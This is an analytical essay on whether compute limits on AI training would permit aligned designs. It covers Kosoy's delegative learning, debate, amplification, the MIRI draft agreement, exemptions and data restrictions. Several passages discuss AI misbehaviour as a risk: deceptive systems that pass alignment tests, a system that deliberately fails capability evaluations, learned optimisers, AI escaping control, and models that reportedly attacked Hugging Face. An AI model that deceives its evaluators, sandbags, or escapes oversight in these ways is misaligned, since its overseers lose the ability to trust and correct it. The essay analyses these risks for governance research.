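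Most learning algorithms with a guarantee of this kind avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps, or that the agent can start again after each attempt. These algorithms eventually try everything, so in a world with traps they would enter every trap they encountered. Kosoy considers this unacceptable for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, if a simulation can't reproduce all the details of the real world.

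Her solution is an adviser, for example a human expert. In each round, the agent can act or delegate. If it delegates, the adviser chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and the result. The adviser must never enter a trap and, in any state, must have a chance greater than some small ε of choosing the best action. If there are no traps, an adviser who acts at random qualifies, so an agent that always delegated might learn nothing useful.

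The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each describes how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves.
2. It draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action should be safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates.
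4. After each round, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

If the agent never discarded hypotheses, one absurd hypothesis could make it delegate indefinitely. Discarding them lets it take calculated risks, with a small chance of discarding the true one. Delegation also becomes rarer because the agent delegates only when it would learn something from the adviser's choice. Each delegation provides at least a minimum amount of information on average, and the agent has a limited amount to learn about which hypothesis is true.

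### How much slower is delegative learning?

Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations no faster than H^(1/4). For ordinary learning, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical regret bound of roughly the square root of the number of rounds. This bound assumes the learner sees the correct answer after every round, but well-known bounds for reinforcement learning without traps grow at about the same rate.

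The table below compares the two rates, with H as the number of rounds and all constants set to 1. The percentages are the average loss per round.

| Horizon in rounds | Regret, ordinary learning | Regret, delegative learning | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁴ (0.01%) | 10⁶ (1%) | 100 |
| 10¹² | 10⁶ (0.0001%) | 10⁹ (0.1%) | 1,000 |

Ordinary learning takes 10⁴ rounds to reduce the average loss to 1%, and delegative learning takes 10⁸, ten thousand times as many. To reduce the loss to 0.1%, delegative learning takes a million times as many rounds as ordinary learning. The overhead grows as the target loss shrinks, because the delegative learner always needs the square of the number of rounds that the ordinary learner needs.

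If each round took the same compute and TAI required an average loss of 1%, ARF would be ten thousand times DRF. MRF was only a thousand times DRF in the first example, so no limit could have permitted the aligned design while preventing a learned optimiser.

However, this compares two guarantees, which may be far from how the algorithms perform. Kosoy's is an upper bound, and she does not prove that a better algorithm is impossible. Her bound is also very loose. In full, it contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound would allow the agent to lose everything until the horizon reached 10¹² rounds. A real system would have to consider far more than 100 hypotheses.

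The number of rounds also measures experience, so the overhead is mainly a need for more data. The compute per round need not rise much, because the agent checks whether an action is safe by going through its list of hypotheses, which it must do anyway to update their probabilities. More rounds still mean more total compute, but a developer who could provide useful experience in advance might avoid many of them.

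The ordinary rate applies only when mistakes are recoverable. In a world with traps, an ordinary learner may lose almost everything, and a delegative learner would then earn more reward. The developer of an unaligned system would also need some safeguard, at least against accidents that would destroy the system or stop it from earning rewards. But a catastrophe for humanity might not reduce the unaligned system's reward, in which case it could learn at the ordinary rate while an aligned system would have to be careful.

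### Do the safeguards cause the slow rate?

More recent work suggests that the safeguards may not be the main cause. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned if there were no risk of catastrophe, the agent can learn it despite that risk, and will need help less and less often.

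Kosoy's proof covers only a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to infinitely many states. Their agent asks for help whenever its situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already shown it what to do. If n numbers describe each situation, both total regret and the number of questions grow no faster than about

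T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

over T rounds. With n = 1, the exponent is 3/4, the same as Kosoy's for regret. With n = 10 it is 21/22, so the average loss falls extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would need 10²² rounds to reduce it to 10%, compared with 100 rounds at the square-root rate.

This slow rate is not necessarily a result of alignment. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko had already obtained a bound with exactly the same exponent in 2012, for a learner whose mistakes are all recoverable. The slow rate therefore seems to come mostly from the number of different situations, since the agent has to learn about each region of a space with many dimensions. An unaligned system would face that problem too. The two results measure regret against different standards, however, so they don't rule out that caution also slows learning.

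Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent data in advance could significantly improve their bounds. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before they act, so they may not start from the ignorance the theory assumes.

The adviser may be a bigger problem than the rate. Plaut and colleagues compare their agent only with its mentor, so they guarantee only that it will be about as good as the mentor. Kosoy's agent can become better than its adviser, but only if the adviser has some chance of taking the best action in every state. A human would rarely happen to take the best action in a superhuman plan. If the adviser's minimum chance of taking the best action fell from one in ten to one in a billion, Kosoy's bound on regret would rise roughly a hundredfold, and her bound on delegations roughly a millionfold. A human adviser would also have to avoid traps in situations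 they did not understand, and giving the agent more compute would not make them better at this.

### The cost of debate and amplification

Other proposals also depend on human judgement. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is more convincing. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and developers train a new model to give the same answers directly, which then becomes the assistant for the next round. People are too slow to judge millions of training examples, so a model usually has to predict what they would say.

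Some of the extra compute is easy to estimate. Suppose that pre-training takes 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes another 10²⁴, with the model writing one answer to each question and a program scoring it. In a debate, two copies of the model might write five arguments each, and a third copy might write a verdict, making eleven texts instead of one. If each text is about as long as the original answer, reinforcement learning would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and total training compute would be about 1.9 times as high. If reinforcement learning had originally taken as much compute as pre-training, the total would be six times as high.

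Amplification can take much more compute if developers apply it naively. If a person splits a question into ten parts for ten assistants, each assistant splits its part into ten, and so on for five levels, the last level alone takes 100,000 answers. Training a new model after each level avoids this growth, because each training example then takes only about ten answers from the previous model. Developers have to train five times, but each round can start from the last model and may need relatively few examples.

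These overheads are multiples that a regulator could allow for. Kosoy's concern is harder to quantify. An unaligned AI works on a problem directly, whereas these methods add the task of modelling human judgement. They may also fail to use what Christiano calls inaccessible information, which a model has but people cannot check. For example, a model might predict a company's failure from a pattern that nobody can verify or follow. An unaligned system could bet against the company, but a debater would have to convince the judge. If it couldn't, even an accurate prediction would go unused. More compute might help it find a better argument, but there may not be one that a human judge can follow.

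Christiano accepts that a model trained to imitate its overseer, or to win the overseer's approval, is not meant to exceed the overseer's abilities. He hopes to avoid this ceiling through amplification, in which the overseer includes AI assistants and improves with each round. The overhead then depends on whether each new model keeps nearly all the ability of the larger system it imitates, and whether that system can discover everything an unaligned AI would learn on its own.

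Kosoy is less sure that her design PreDCA would have a large overhead. In PreDCA, the AI uses its model of the world to work out which agents created it and what they want, then adopts their goals. It does not need to simulate a human judge at every step. But PreDCA's objective is more complicated than the default objective in the same theory, and Kosoy thinks this might increase the data or computation the AI needs.

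### Must aligned AI use parts that people understand?

An aligned design might also have to avoid efficient components that nobody understands. Deep learning uses many tricks that developers adopted because they worked in experiments. If researchers can prove an algorithm safe only by leaving these tricks out, an unaligned system that uses them will have an advantage.

The extra compute could be large. If an aligned design had to give up an improvement as big as the transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM at 10²³ FLOP, its overhead would exceed the thousandfold gap between DRF and MRF in the first example. Proofs can also rely on slow methods. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it begins by computing a large set of representative policies. They also mention techniques that avoid computing the whole set, so a developer would not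 always have to run the method used in the proof.

Kosoy's optimistic possibility is that an effective heuristic must be doing roughly the same thing as some rigorous algorithm, so a good theory should predict its behaviour well enough for developers to use it safely. The pessimistic possibility is that alignment depends on details that the heuristic obscures. For example, two networks might make almost equally good predictions while only one represents its objective in a form that researchers can check. The optimistic view is more plausible for components that only improve predictions than for those that choose goals or plans. If developers could use heuristics for prediction and rigorous methods for choosing goals and plans, they might keep most of the efficiency, since prediction probably takes most of the training compute. They would have to separate the two kinds of component, which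 is difficult in a single neural network.

### How far have theory-based designs come?

Kosoy's current proposal, computational superimitation, is that an AI should infer what a person is trying to achieve and pursue it more competently than the person could. She hopes researchers will eventually build superintelligence this way. First, she wants to reduce the theory's assumptions to a simple core, study their consequences, and connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Her group would then build scaled-down models and examine them with interpretability tools (methods for finding out what happens inside a model) derived from the same theory. One critic worries that very few people understand the assumptions well enough to question them.

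Kosoy supports a global moratorium that would apply to her own group. Without one, she does not promise to wait for academic consensus, and she might forgo still stronger validation if unaligned superintelligence were about to emerge elsewhere. An aligned project might therefore have to start before anyone had found the version of its design that needs the least compute, and the compute it needed then could be well above ARF.

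In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving explicit probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system could help with research, or serve as a guardrail by estimating whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

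Bengio and his colleagues expect more compute to make these probabilities more accurate, and so the system safer. If so, a strict compute limit could reduce safety as well as capability. The guardrail would also have to understand the plans of the agent it supervised. If this took as much training as the agent, total training compute would roughly double, though the two systems might share much of their training. But a Scientist AI that only answers questions might not count as transformative, in which case its training compute would not be an estimate of ARF.

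Neither proposal includes an estimate of the FLOP needed to train a transformative version. An estimate would require at least a working small model and some evidence of how its performance improves with scale. More researchers are now trying to provide the missing theory. According to Clark (2026, *Import AI 461*), people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus have founded a non-profit, Sequent, because they think "alignment is not on track". It plans to work on several neglected approaches that could give more confidence in the safety of superintelligence.

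### What does alignment training cost today?

For current language models, alignment training itself can take very little compute. OpenAI reported in 2022 that training the largest version of InstructGPT to follow instructions using human feedback took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That was less than 2% of the roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, the model it started from. By one measure, alignment training even saved compute, since people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

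Later results are less favourable. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that this made them worse at reasoning. Such a loss can matter more than the compute used for the safety training. If safety training adds 1% to the training compute but leaves the model performing only as well as one trained with half as much, the developer would need about twice as much compute to recover the lost performance.

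Some safeguards instead increase the compute needed to run a model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. They increased the compute needed to run the main model by 23.7%. Anthropic's next version, in early 2026, reduced this overhead to about 1%. A limit on training compute would count the compute used to train the classifiers, but not the compute used to run them. The rapid improvement also suggests that the first measurement of an overhead can be much too high.

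These figures, however, are for making a model more helpful or less willing to assist with crimes, which people can largely judge from its answers, and not for giving it the right objective. A deceptive system could pass the same tests, so the figures don't tell us how much compute alignment needs or establish that ARF is only a few per cent above DRF. The models that attacked Hugging Face had presumably been through alignment training too.

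Companies also choose how much compute to use for alignment training, and nobody knows whether it is enough. OpenAI could have multiplied the extra training compute for InstructGPT by ten and still added less than 20% to GPT-3's total. But if human feedback stops working once people can no longer judge the answers, using more compute on it will not help. And if aligned TAI needs a new kind of algorithm, as Kosoy believes, the compute used to adjust a language model is little guide to how much aligned TAI would need.

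A more useful experiment would train aligned and unaligned versions of the same design at several sizes and compare how much compute each needs to reach a given level of ability. If the aligned version needed about 1.2 times as much compute throughout the range from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be some reason to expect a small overhead for TAI. If the ratio doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, it would rise from 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 19 at 10²⁴. Kosoy's scaled-down models could eventually provide such data, but researchers would also need a way to check that the aligned versions really were aligned.

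## What limits have been proposed, and what do they exempt?

Nobody who proposes a limit knows where the three frontiers lie. The main proposals would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They also differ in what they would allow above the limit and restrict below it.

### Thresholds in law

The compute thresholds that governments have adopted impose duties on developers but do not cap training compute. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is no longer in force. California's SB 1047 would have started with the same threshold, but the governor vetoed it. State laws that passed, such as California's SB 53 of 2025, also use 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 53, developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must publish their plans for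 managing catastrophic risks.

None of these laws forbids a company to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP if it fulfils its duties.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals and found that they generally use lower thresholds than laws. This is probably because a reporting duty can wait until a model is among the largest ever trained, whereas a ban has to apply before any model becomes dangerous.

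Their own proposal, which falls between a duty and a ban, would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it considered the risks unacceptable.

### Proposals to forbid training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposals from 2025: the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others; and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

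The table below also includes two earlier drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains a complete treaty, and Tolga Bilge proposed a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation the same year.

| Proposal | Forbids training above | Restricts training above | Maximum processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | – |
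| Bilge, 2023 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP (one joint laboratory only) | – |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists it as a ban, but their 2025 paper gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny". That paper is mostly about how to stop training above whatever limit governments choose, for instance with chips that count their own operations and shut down.

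The two proposals with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP differ in strictness because they allow different processing speeds. One allows 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100 chips, and a run at that speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. The other allows 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, at which the same run would take more than three years and a one-year run could use only about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers could not combine facilities to get around this lower speed limit, it would usually constrain them before the limit on total compute did.

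### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft is the most detailed of these proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body would administer the rules.

A training run of up to 10²² FLOP would need no approval. That is enough to train a language model with about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens, and it would take 16 H100 chips about a week. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would first have to provide the code, the data and a compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exemption.

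The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of an existing model. The limit is there mainly because of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so a government could not realistically stop people from using them, but it could still try to prevent large modifications.

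This still lets developers improve existing models considerably. A developer could start from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, forty times what the agreement allows for a new model. The post-training limit is twenty times the compute OpenAI used to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. Reasoning training has improved some test results as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If existing models are close to MRF, the 10²³ limit may matter more than the 10²⁴ limit.

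The draft also applies the post-training limit to each run, but leaves unclear whether several runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a series of runs above 10²² FLOP, but smaller ones would not need their approval.

Finally, the agreement would restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning researchers could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

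Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about this but consider it necessary. If ordinary algorithmic progress continued, regulators would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. A single discovery could also greatly reduce compute requirements with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced them about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of average progress. If another kind of AI succeeded, it might need so much less compute than deep learning that the limits on training would not stop it.

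In Kosoy's terms, the research restrictions are an attempt to close the direct route, which no compute limit above ARF can do.

### Why 10²⁴?

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are meant to let people have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them before training.

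Scaling laws do not solve this problem. They predict how much better a model will get at predicting text as its training compute increases, but somebody would still have to work out what that improvement means for the model's ability to do research or deceive people. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

MIRI proposes a limit well below the compute used to train the largest existing models. It argues that those models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices to make biological weapons or speeding up AI research. The limit also has to allow for algorithmic progress during the one or two years that MIRI assumed would pass before the agreement takes effect. A higher limit would have been easier to enforce, because 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but MIRI gave this less weight.

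MIRI calls the result "a gamble". It is betting that nobody could train superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP using the algorithms and data available when the agreement began. It is also betting that 10²² FLOP, the lower threshold, would not be enough even if somebody secretly discovered better methods. Superintelligence is a higher standard than TAI, so even if MIRI is right on both counts, the agreement might still permit an AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

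MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. This is a good argument if a lower limit is always safer, but in Kosoy's model it isn't, because a lower limit may fall in the DRF–ARF gap. Even so, a limit that rules out an aligned design does little harm while nobody has one. The analogy becomes weaker once somebody has such a design and needs more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

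In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Miotti and Wasil would have countries review their limit at a conference in Geneva at least once a year. If efficiency improves sixteenfold per year, as one estimate suggests, a limit could be far out of date by the next conference.

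### Which number fits between ARF and MRF?

None of these limits is right in every case. Suppose, as in the first example, that aligned TAI takes ten times as much compute as unaligned TAI built directly, and a learned optimiser takes a thousand times as much. The table shows what each limit would permit for three invented values of DRF. A "selective" limit permits aligned TAI and prevents a learned optimiser, but it still permits unaligned TAI built directly.

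| DRF | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²² FLOP | selective | selective | permits all TAI |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | permits only unaligned TAI | selective | permits all TAI |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | permits no TAI | permits no TAI | selective |

Estimates of a human brain's lifetime computation range from about 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP and give a rough idea of DRF. All three rows are therefore plausible, and a limit that is good in one can be useless or harmful in another.

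A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. It would stop a learned optimiser only if today's methods need more compute than that to reach TAI, and the margin would shrink as those methods became more efficient. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would also require developers to have a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards. Whether they prevented a learned optimiser between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP would depend on who received a licence.

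Scher and colleagues want a halt until researchers have solved alignment, so they are not seeking a selective limit. For them, the best entry in the table is "permits no TAI". A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves this in the third row. In the other two rows, anyone who found the algorithms and avoided the inspectors would have enough compute for unaligned TAI, so the agreement would depend on its research restrictions.

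### Exemptions for narrow systems

The MIRI draft allows the technical body to exempt activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt project could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or expect approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some theory supports treating narrow systems differently. In the model by Hubinger and colleagues, learned search is most useful when a system faces many different kinds of situation, so training is less likely to produce it in a network that only examines X-rays than in a general assistant. The case for exempting self-driving is less clear, because traffic is varied and driving requires planning. A car's software could contain a learned optimiser, though without knowledge beyond driving it probably couldn't do much.

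Exemptions for narrow systems, such as safe medical models, reduce the benefits lost during a halt, but they don't permit the development of the aligned transformative AI that would allow the halt to end.

The draft's exemptions might not permit an aligned system powerful enough to defend the world against unaligned ones. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and forbids countries to develop it "by any means". This definition applies regardless of a system's goals. The defensive system might well have that ability, in which case it would be illegal even though it was aligned. The coalition would have to amend or end the agreement before developing it.

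Case-by-case exemptions are harder to abuse than a general exemption for safety work, which would let developers present capability training as safety training. Under the MIRI draft, officials would judge each type of project, and either the United States or China could veto their decision. However, a useful safety experiment could then become a subject of negotiation between rivals.

### Whitelists

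A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only training methods on a whitelist that the technical body would maintain. MIRI expects that developers could keep using algorithms from before the agreement. Inspectors would treat anything newer as a sign of illegal research.

The whitelist would help block the direct route, since the missing key algorithms would not be on it. But it selects methods by age rather than safety. It would permit the methods that Kosoy expects to produce a misaligned learned optimiser at sufficient scale, so the 10²⁴ limit would have to keep training below that scale. It would also exclude any new algorithm designed for alignment, just as it would exclude a dangerous new one.

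The technical body could add the new algorithm to the whitelist once convinced that the algorithm was safe, but developers might then be able to use it without its safeguards. To prevent this, the body would have to approve complete designs, including their training objectives, instead of separate techniques. The draft definition refers only to "approved AI methods and techniques", so it does not make clear whether approval would apply to complete designs.

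### Tools instead of agents

Aguirre would permit safe AI by distinguishing between autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the danger comes from systems with a high degree of all three, and would prefer developers to build tools that lack at least one. A program that predicts protein structures may be highly intelligent but is neither general nor autonomous. A research assistant could be intelligent and general without being autonomous if it only answered questions and left people to act on the answers.

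Whether a system pursues goals over time is closer to what makes a learned optimiser dangerous than a FLOP count is. A system that doesn't would have little reason to deceive its makers. Tools also let people benefit from large training runs without waiting for a theory of alignment.

Tools are easy to make autonomous. A user can connect a question-answering model to a program that carries out its suggestions and reports the results, then let it run unattended. Training a model to be good at long tasks, for which there is strong commercial demand, also makes it more autonomous. If TAI has to make and carry out long-term plans to defend against other AI, as Kosoy believes, a tool cannot replace it. If many people with good tools could provide the same defence, ARF would matter much less.

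A compute limit doesn't distinguish between tools and agents, so somebody would have to inspect the systems. Scholefield and colleagues call AI model evaluation an immature science, and quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite an argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. However, a deceptive system might fail on purpose, so its failure would be only weak evidence that it is safe.

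The effect of a licensing scheme therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that a system is dangerous, most developers will get a licence, and the scheme will work much like existing laws. If developers must show that a system is safe, as Miotti and Wasil have argued they should, nobody could get a licence for TAI until alignment could be reliably verified. The scheme would then work like a halt from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, even though the formal ban starts at 10²⁷.

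### An exempt international project

Another way to make room for aligned AI is to exempt one organisation from the limit. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a body that several governments would run together. Only this body could train models above a compute threshold, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability in most kinds of mental work.

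*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti and Wasil, describes MAGIC as a highly secure organisation with closed facilities and an isolated network. Its researchers would study how to control very powerful AI. Because nobody else could legally compete with them, they would not have to hurry.

In Bilge's version, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models with more than 10²³ FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty would only commit countries to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency to study powerful AI, and it does not explicitly exempt the agency from the limit on training compute.

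In Kosoy's model, exempting one project from the general limit can permit aligned TAI while preventing everyone else from building unaligned TAI, which a uniform limit cannot do. Suppose DRF is 10²⁴ FLOP and ARF is 10²⁵. If the project's limit is 3 × 10²⁵ and everyone else's is 10²³, only the project can build TAI, and it has enough compute to build the aligned kind. A uniform limit of 3 × 10²⁵ would also permit aligned TAI, but every other developer could then build unaligned TAI directly.

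One objection to exempting MAGIC is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. An AI that escapes human control is just as dangerous if an international body trained it, and tight security may not contain it. If training above the threshold is safe, other countries will ask why they cannot do it too, and if it isn't, MAGIC should not do it either. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend politically, because governments don't have to agree on whom to trust.

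This is a strong argument against letting a project train without limit from the start. It is weaker against a project with its own ceiling, such as Bilge's, or one that has to satisfy outside reviewers before each larger run. The risk also depends on pressure to move quickly, as well as on technical knowledge. A project without competitors can wait until it understands one system before training the next, which a company in a race may not do. But officials would have to resist pressure for results from the governments funding the project.

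The argument is also weaker if researchers do find an aligned design, because somebody then has to train it. Scher and colleagues leave this for the end of the halt, listing a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. Nobody would get an exemption before the science is ready, but the project would start with less practical experience.

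### Would the research restrictions stop alignment theory?

An aligned design of the kind Kosoy wants would need years of theoretical work, and the MIRI draft could restrict that work. Her research group has suggested that its theory might lead to learning algorithms that compete with deep learning. The draft restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop it. A theory that explained how to build intelligence efficiently would fit that description even if its purpose was alignment.

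The draft article on research does not name an exemption for alignment work. Such work is evidently meant to continue, though, since a successful record of alignment research is one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also says that it would give the world time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. The draft leaves the technical body to decide which alignment research would contribute too much to AI capabilities.

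The effect on research would depend on whether officials classified a theory as controlled or prohibited. Kosoy's group could probably accept the controlled category, because her plan already postpones results that could directly improve capabilities and she supports a moratorium that would apply to her group. A prohibition would be far more damaging, because researchers could not publish the theory or teach it to students, and few outsiders could check it for mistakes.

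The draft cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Secrecy would help keep the direct route closed, but it would be a poor way to develop a theory humanity might have to rely on. The draft also relies on countries to investigate their own researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small team with ordinary hardware could be hard to detect.

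The training rules would also restrict experiments. Kosoy's group wants to test its theory on scaled-down models. Below 10²² FLOP, these experiments would need no approval if the research was legal. Above that, a new algorithm would have to be whitelisted or exempted. Experiments to measure the alignment overhead would be most informative at the largest sizes. If the technical body refused permission, researchers would have to stop at 10²² FLOP and extrapolate to larger sizes.

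A better draft would create a separate review process for alignment theory. A small group of cleared reviewers could examine results that are useful for both alignment and capability, arrange independent checks, and permit particular experiments above 10²² FLOP. The reviewers would still face hard decisions about individual results, but this would remove the risk that officials prohibit alignment theory because no rule mentions it.

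### Is it enough to study existing models?

Carlsmith, unlike Kosoy, wants alignment research on actual AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. The MIRI draft permits part of this. Researchers could study the internals of existing models, use them as assistants, and give them up to 10²³ FLOP of additional training, which is ample for many alignment experiments.

However, they could not train a system much more capable than its predecessors to test whether an alignment method still works. Carlsmith's plan probably depends on such systems, both as research subjects and as researchers. If today's models are not good enough to make real progress on alignment, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent the training of better ones.

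Scher and colleagues accept that a plan to automate alignment research might work if companies were much more cautious, but they call it "an irresponsible gamble" for two reasons. First, early AGI may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and creating a more capable system with a better chance would involve more of the risk that the research is supposed to remove. Second, the AIs doing the research would have to be trustworthy, either because they were already aligned or because they could do useful work under control despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of either.

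These are good reasons not to rely solely on automated research, but they are less convincing as reasons to forbid every step beyond existing models. An AI assistant can be useful without solving the whole problem, for example by checking proofs, where mistakes and deception are relatively easy to detect. Checking an AI's claim that a new training method produces the right goals is much harder, so progress there may depend more on human researchers.

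Both sides also have to deal with alignment failures that appear only in more capable systems, which experiments on existing models would miss. Carlsmith's approach, which is to build slightly more capable models and test each one carefully, could reveal these failures earlier, but only if the first serious one is small enough to survive. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear at a level of capability where humanity could not recover from a mistake. If they are right, each increase in the limit would be a gamble like the choice of 10²⁴, but with a more powerful system.

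## Would limits on training data be more selective?

Limits on training data could in principle be more selective than compute limits, because they affect what a model learns as well as how much. For example, a rule requiring doors of several colours would exclude the maze agent described earlier that was trained only with red doors but permit the one trained with doors of every colour, which a limit on FLOPs could not do.

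A cap on quantity, such as 10¹³ tokens, would make little use of this advantage, because developers could still choose any tokens they liked. Most of the debate is therefore about content restrictions, which forbid certain material or require its owner's permission.

### Which data carry human values?

In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Matthew Barnett wrote, "If deep learning architectures are marble, data is the sculptor." Restricting data rules out some of the programs that training could find, and a law meant to protect artists' incomes would do so without regard to safety. Barnett imagined the US Congress allowing commercial models to be trained only on very permissively licensed material, such as public-domain works. Talking to such a model might be like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. More seriously, developers who found that a dataset helped with alignment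 might not be allowed to use it, whereas in 2022 they could usually obtain any data that wasn't private.

Barnett also worried that once a government had built its rules around copyright, replacing them with rules designed for safety could be very difficult. He therefore thought "better than nothing" was usually a poor reason to support a law. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, because there might be no second chance to regulate it. People who expect such AI before December 2027, five years after his post, can accept his reasoning and still support an imperfect law.

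Quintin Pope raised a more specific worry about alignment in a comment. Language models first learn by imitation, predicting what people write, and Pope considers this the main way they acquire human values. If a law greatly reduced the number of people whose writing a model could learn from, the imitation would be less robust and might miss subtler parts of human values. Pope also thought such a law might be unfair to the people left out.

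There is some evidence that the content of early training affects how aligned a model's choices are. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in what they read about AI. The researchers removed most text about AI from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data. Each model then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios:

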